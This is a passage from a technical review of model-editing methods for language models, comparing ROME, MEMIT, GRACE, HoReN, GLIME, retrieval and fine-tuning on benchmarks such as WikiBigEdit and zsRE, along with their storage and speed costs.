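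ROME works only on GPT-style models, so it appears only in a third test, where GPT-2 XL received 1,392 corrections to invented details in biographies. Perplexity on the corrected sentences (lower is better) fell from 132.7 to 103.8 with ROME and to 7.1 with GRACE, but rose to 1,755 with MEND. Perplexity is also measured with the correct earlier tokens supplied, so GRACE's low score doesn't conflict with its failure in Yang and colleagues' test. The comparison did not include MEMIT.

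### Half a million changes to Wikidata

WikiBigEdit, the dataset of Wikidata changes from the earlier tests of long edit sequences, is the largest stream of real changes discussed here. Thede, Roth and colleagues (2025) built it for *Understanding the Limits of Lifelong Knowledge Editing in LLMs* by comparing successive Wikidata snapshots between February and July 2024. They turned the differences into 506,035 questions in eight time steps and added rewordings, two-step questions, and questions about similar facts that should stay the same.

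In Thede and colleagues' tests, ROME, R-ROME and MEMIT collapsed within the first few hundred updates to Llama-2-7B. WISE avoided collapse, but its accuracy returned to the unedited model's level within 10,000 updates. They didn't test MEND, but it kept almost none of its edits when Ma and colleagues later ran it on WikiBigEdit.

Thede and colleagues concluded that the editors available at the time were unsuitable for streams this long. Newer editors have weakened that conclusion, because UltraEdit kept most of its edits in Ma and colleagues' run.

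Wikidata changes are also only a rough proxy for the corrections a developer would want to make. *WiDiff* (2026), which presents a tool for extracting these changes, notes that some reflect events in the world, while others fix data errors or come from vandalism and disagreements between contributors. WikiBigEdit filters its data, but many of its questions are still about old facts, such as who supervised Omar Khayyám's doctorate.

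### Medical images

Zhu, Wu and Shen (2026), in *Evaluating and Understanding Model Editing for Medical Vision Language Models*, tested editors on models that answer questions about medical images. Their benchmark has 16,276 questions, and the models wrote their own answers. They compared MEND, GRACE, LoRA fine-tuning and BalancEdit, which works like GRACE but sets the reach of each edit separately. ROME and MEMIT were not included. These are the ranges across four medical models after sequential editing:

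| | MEND | GRACE | BalancEdit | LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corrects the edited case | 9–31% | 33–54% | 60–72% | 58–98% |
| Keeps other right answers about the same image | 14–57% | 33–67% | 55–77% | 3–11% |
| Carries over to images with several findings | 4–10% | 6–26% | 22–31% | 34–68% |
| Harmonic mean of all ten tests | 7–23% | 7–27% | 39–46% | 21–36% |

LoRA was usually the best at making corrections, but it ruined about nine in ten of the model's other correct answers about the same image. BalancEdit was safer, but in one of its failures, an edit that taught a model to recognise lung consolidation in a patient's scan also made it report consolidation in that patient's healthy scan taken three months later.

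Zhu and colleagues attribute much of the difficulty to the models' hidden states, which point in very similar directions even for unrelated body parts, so an edit to one condition can easily affect another.

### Fine-tuning as a rival

Fine-tuning looks much better when it trains on more than the edits themselves. In their runs of 10,000 edits to GPT-J, Gangadhar and Stratos added 15 rewordings of each edit as well as the protected facts described earlier. These are the overall scores, alongside those from the MEMIT paper:

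| | zsRE | CounterFact |
|---|---|---|
| MEND | 20.0 | 23.1 |
| ROME | 2.6 | 50.3 |
| MEMIT | 50.8 | 85.8 |
| Fine-tuning with added data | 62.0 | 86.5 |

Training took 2 to 2.5 hours on eight GPUs. The model's fluency score fell sharply to 352, compared with 622 before editing and 620 after MEMIT. Adding ordinary Wikipedia text to the training data raised it to 609 and lowered the CounterFact score by less than two points.

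Fine-tuning also did well on WikiBigEdit. Thede and colleagues trained LoRA adapters at each time step, and the model learned new facts reasonably well for about the first 100,000 updates before accuracy declined. Merging the adapters from successive time steps worked better after that point and caused little forgetting. With either method, the trained model runs as fast as an edited one.

### Retrieval as a rival

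A retrieval system stores each new fact as text, finds the entries most similar to a question, and puts them in the prompt. On WikiBigEdit, this gave almost perfect accuracy on the stored questions, 78.6% on rewordings, and 66.2% on questions rewritten in the style of a character such as a pirate or a detective. Responses took at most twice as long, even with all 506,035 entries stored.

Accuracy on older rewordings declined as the store filled up, because irrelevant entries interfered. Accuracy on two-step questions hardly improved. These questions don't name the middle entity, so the system found both of the facts it needed only 10% of the time.

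Finding the right note doesn't guarantee that the model uses it properly. Zhao and Wu tested five models with a correct note in the prompt. On questions where the old fact was still in the weights, the models gave the old answer 5% to 46% of the time. They also gave the note's answer 5% to 24% of the time on CounterFact questions about neighbouring subjects, which they could answer without the note.

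Their remedy borrows from ROME. They compute a key $k_m$ for the subject of each note and compare it with the keys $k$ that a new question produces:

$$r_m = \frac{k_m^T C^{-1} k}{k_m^T C^{-1} k_m}$$

$r_m$ is the same fraction that gives a ROME edit's side effect on another key. It equals 1 for the note's own key, and the system shows the note only if $r_m$ is above a threshold. With 300 stored notes, this check raised the share of neighbouring facts that Qwen3-8B still answered correctly from 65% to 97%. The system also adds a pair of small vectors to the model's hidden states, which make the model more likely to use relevant notes and ignore others. With these vectors, the models gave the old answer at most 1.5% of the time.

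Facts stored as text are also easy to update. In a test where 50 of 100 stored facts later changed, the model gave the outdated answer 51% of the time when it had both the old and new notes, and 0.7% of the time when the old notes were deleted. When a single weight edit contained both versions, only 1.3% of the answers were up to date.

### A memory lookup step by step

GRACE keeps its corrections in a list next to one layer of the model. Each entry has a key, a value and a radius. The key is the hidden state that the corrected prompt produced, and the value is a vector trained to make the model give the right answer. For every new prompt, the following happens:

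1. The model processes the prompt up to the chosen layer. GRACE takes the hidden state of the last token as its query.
2. GRACE finds the stored key closest to the query.
3. If the distance is smaller than that key's radius, GRACE replaces the layer's output for that token with the stored value. Otherwise the layer works as usual.
4. The remaining layers process the result and produce the answer.

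Suppose the entry for "Who is the prime minister of the UK?" has the key $(1, 0)$ and a radius of 0.5. A prompt with the query $(1.2, 0.3)$ is 0.36 away, so it gets the new answer. "Who is the UK PM?" might produce $(1.5, 0.6)$, which is 0.78 away, so GRACE does nothing and the model gives its old answer.

A larger radius would match this rewording but also more unrelated prompts. When a new correction falls close to an entry with a different answer, GRACE shrinks the older entry's radius so that the two regions don't overlap. As the list grows, these conflicts make rewordings harder to match.

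GRACE misses most rewordings from the start. In *HoReN*'s test on zsRE with Llama-3.1-8B, GRACE's generalisation was 6% after 100 edits and 5% after 1,000. Its near-zero scores in Yang and colleagues' test probably have the same cause, because putting instructions before a question also changes the hidden state.

### Other ways to match a prompt

SERAC, which Mitchell and colleagues proposed after MEND, trains a classifier to decide whether a stored edit applies to a prompt. If one does, a separate, smaller model answers. Hartvigsen and colleagues tested Defer, an editor inspired by SERAC, but not SERAC itself. After 1,000 zsRE edits, Defer's score on the edited questions was 31, the same as before editing. Defer had none of the extra training data that SERAC uses, so this result is weak evidence about SERAC.

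WISE trains a copy of some of the model's weights on the edits, and a router chooses between the original weights and the copy for each prompt. The copy changes with every edit, so WISE gets worse as edits accumulate. In *HoReN*'s test, WISE's generalisation fell from 79% after 100 edits to 59% after 1,000.

HoReN keeps GRACE's list but changes the matching. It scales all keys and queries to length 1 and compares only their directions. In the example above, the query $(1.5, 0.6)$ has a cosine similarity of 0.93 with the key, which is above the thresholds of 0.80 to 0.85 that HoReN uses for Llama models. HoReN also moves each query $q$ slightly towards the stored keys it resembles before looking for a match:

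$$q \leftarrow \mathrm{normalise}(0.9\,q + 0.1\,\hat q)$$

Here $\hat q$ is a weighted average of the stored keys, scaled to length 1, in which keys similar to the prompt count far more than others. A rewording usually resembles one key strongly, so it moves towards that key, while an unrelated prompt resembles no key in particular and barely moves.

With GRACE-style matching, generalisation after 1,000 edits was 7% in this setup. Comparing only directions raised it to 33%, and adding the shift raised it to 93%. Efficacy, generalisation and specificity all stayed above 89% up to 50,000 zsRE edits, whereas ROME's overall score was already 3% after 100 edits. MEMIT and MEND were not tested.

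These scores may overstate how well all the editors work. GRACE's efficacy in the same test was 99%, which matches its score under conventional evaluation in Yang and colleagues' work but is far above its score under realistic evaluation. HoReN needs a test in which the model writes its own answers after unfamiliar instructions.

### Editing with preference data

Jung and colleagues returned to changing the weights, but with a broader objective. Their editor, GLIME, minimises three losses together:

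$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{edit} + \mathcal{L}_{pref} + 0.1\,\mathcal{L}_{replay}$$

The first makes the new answer likely, and the third repeats three earlier edits. The second uses pairs of responses to prompts unrelated to the edit, one better than the other:

$$\mathcal{L}_{pref} = -\log \sigma\big(\log p(y^+ \mid u) - \log p(y^- \mid u)\big)$$

Here $\sigma$ is the logistic function, $u$ is the prompt, and $y^+$ and $y^-$ are the better and worse responses. This loss rises if an edit makes the model favour worse writing. GLIME also removes any part of each gradient that lies along directions important to earlier edits.

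The table shows the results after 1,000 single MQuAKE edits to Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, with the model writing its own answers:

| | Efficacy | Generalisation | Specificity | Multi-step questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R-ROME | 7.4 | 8.7 | 1.0 | 0.8 |
| MEMIT | 1.4 | 1.4 | 1.0 | 2.0 |
| WISE | 19.3 | 14.7 | 12.1 | 2.8 |
| GRACE | 3.5 | 4.6 | 71.4 | 6.0 |
| AlphaEdit | 60.4 | 51.4 | 20.9 | 7.9 |
| GLIME | 83.0 | 80.0 | 37.9 | 18.4 |

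On zsRE, R-ROME scored 0.4% and MEMIT zero for efficacy, compared with 67.0% for GLIME. MEND was not tested.

The preference loss mattered most for using a fact in a new setting. Without it, efficacy was almost unchanged at 82.6%, but accuracy on multiple-choice questions about the edited facts fell from 63.3% to 1.4%. GLIME preserved general ability about as well as AlphaEdit and took 8.9 seconds per edit, compared with 16.4 for AlphaEdit and 27.8 for MEMIT.

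GLIME is still weak at protecting other facts. Its specificity on zsRE was 13.3%, below AlphaEdit's 18.7%. Models edited with GLIME also still answered more than four in five multi-step questions incorrectly.

### What each approach costs

| Approach | Extra storage after editing | Effect on inference |
|---|---|---|
| ROME, MEMIT, MEND, GLIME | None | None |
| LoRA fine-tuning | None once merged into the weights | None |
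| Retrieval | The text of every fact and a search index | Up to twice as long with 506,035 entries |
| SERAC | The edits, a classifier and a second model | Runs the classifier on every prompt |
| GRACE | Two vectors and a radius per entry | 1.32 times as long in a small T5 model |
| WISE | A second copy of some weights, fixed in size | A routing decision for every prompt |
| HoReN | About 4.1 million numbers per 1,000 edits | Similar to GRACE |

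At 50,000 edits, HoReN's list would hold about 204 million numbers, or 2.5% of the size of an 8-billion-parameter model. WISE needs less memory than HoReN beyond about 15,000 edits. GRACE can be compact when many corrections share an answer. In the zsRE stream, it fitted 1,000 edits into 137 entries, totaling 0.35% of the size of the T5 model.

The added memories are also easier to audit. A developer can read GRACE's entries and delete one without affecting the rest, whereas a long series of weight edits leaves no such record in the model. This also matters for security, because tampering through weight edits is harder to detect.

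### When a weight edit is still the better choice

A weight edit makes most sense when developers can't add anything around the model, for example when they release the weights for other people to run, or when responses must stay as fast as before. It is also reasonable for a few corrections, or for one batch applied to the original model, if the developer tests the edits by having the model write its own answers.

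Weight edits can be more precise than notes. In Zhao and Wu's CounterFact test, Qwen3-8B kept 68% of its right answers about neighbouring subjects when a single note was always in the prompt, compared with 95% after a single weight edit and no note. The model did better on rewordings with the note, getting 88% correct compared with 80% with the edit.

Using both the note and the edit helps with multi-step questions but can worsen the spillover. When both were always active, the model kept only 50% of its right answers about neighbours. Zhao and Wu avoid this by storing each weight edit separately and loading it only when the question's key matches. With 300 facts stored, the model kept about 95% of those answers. Unloading an edit restores the original weights exactly.
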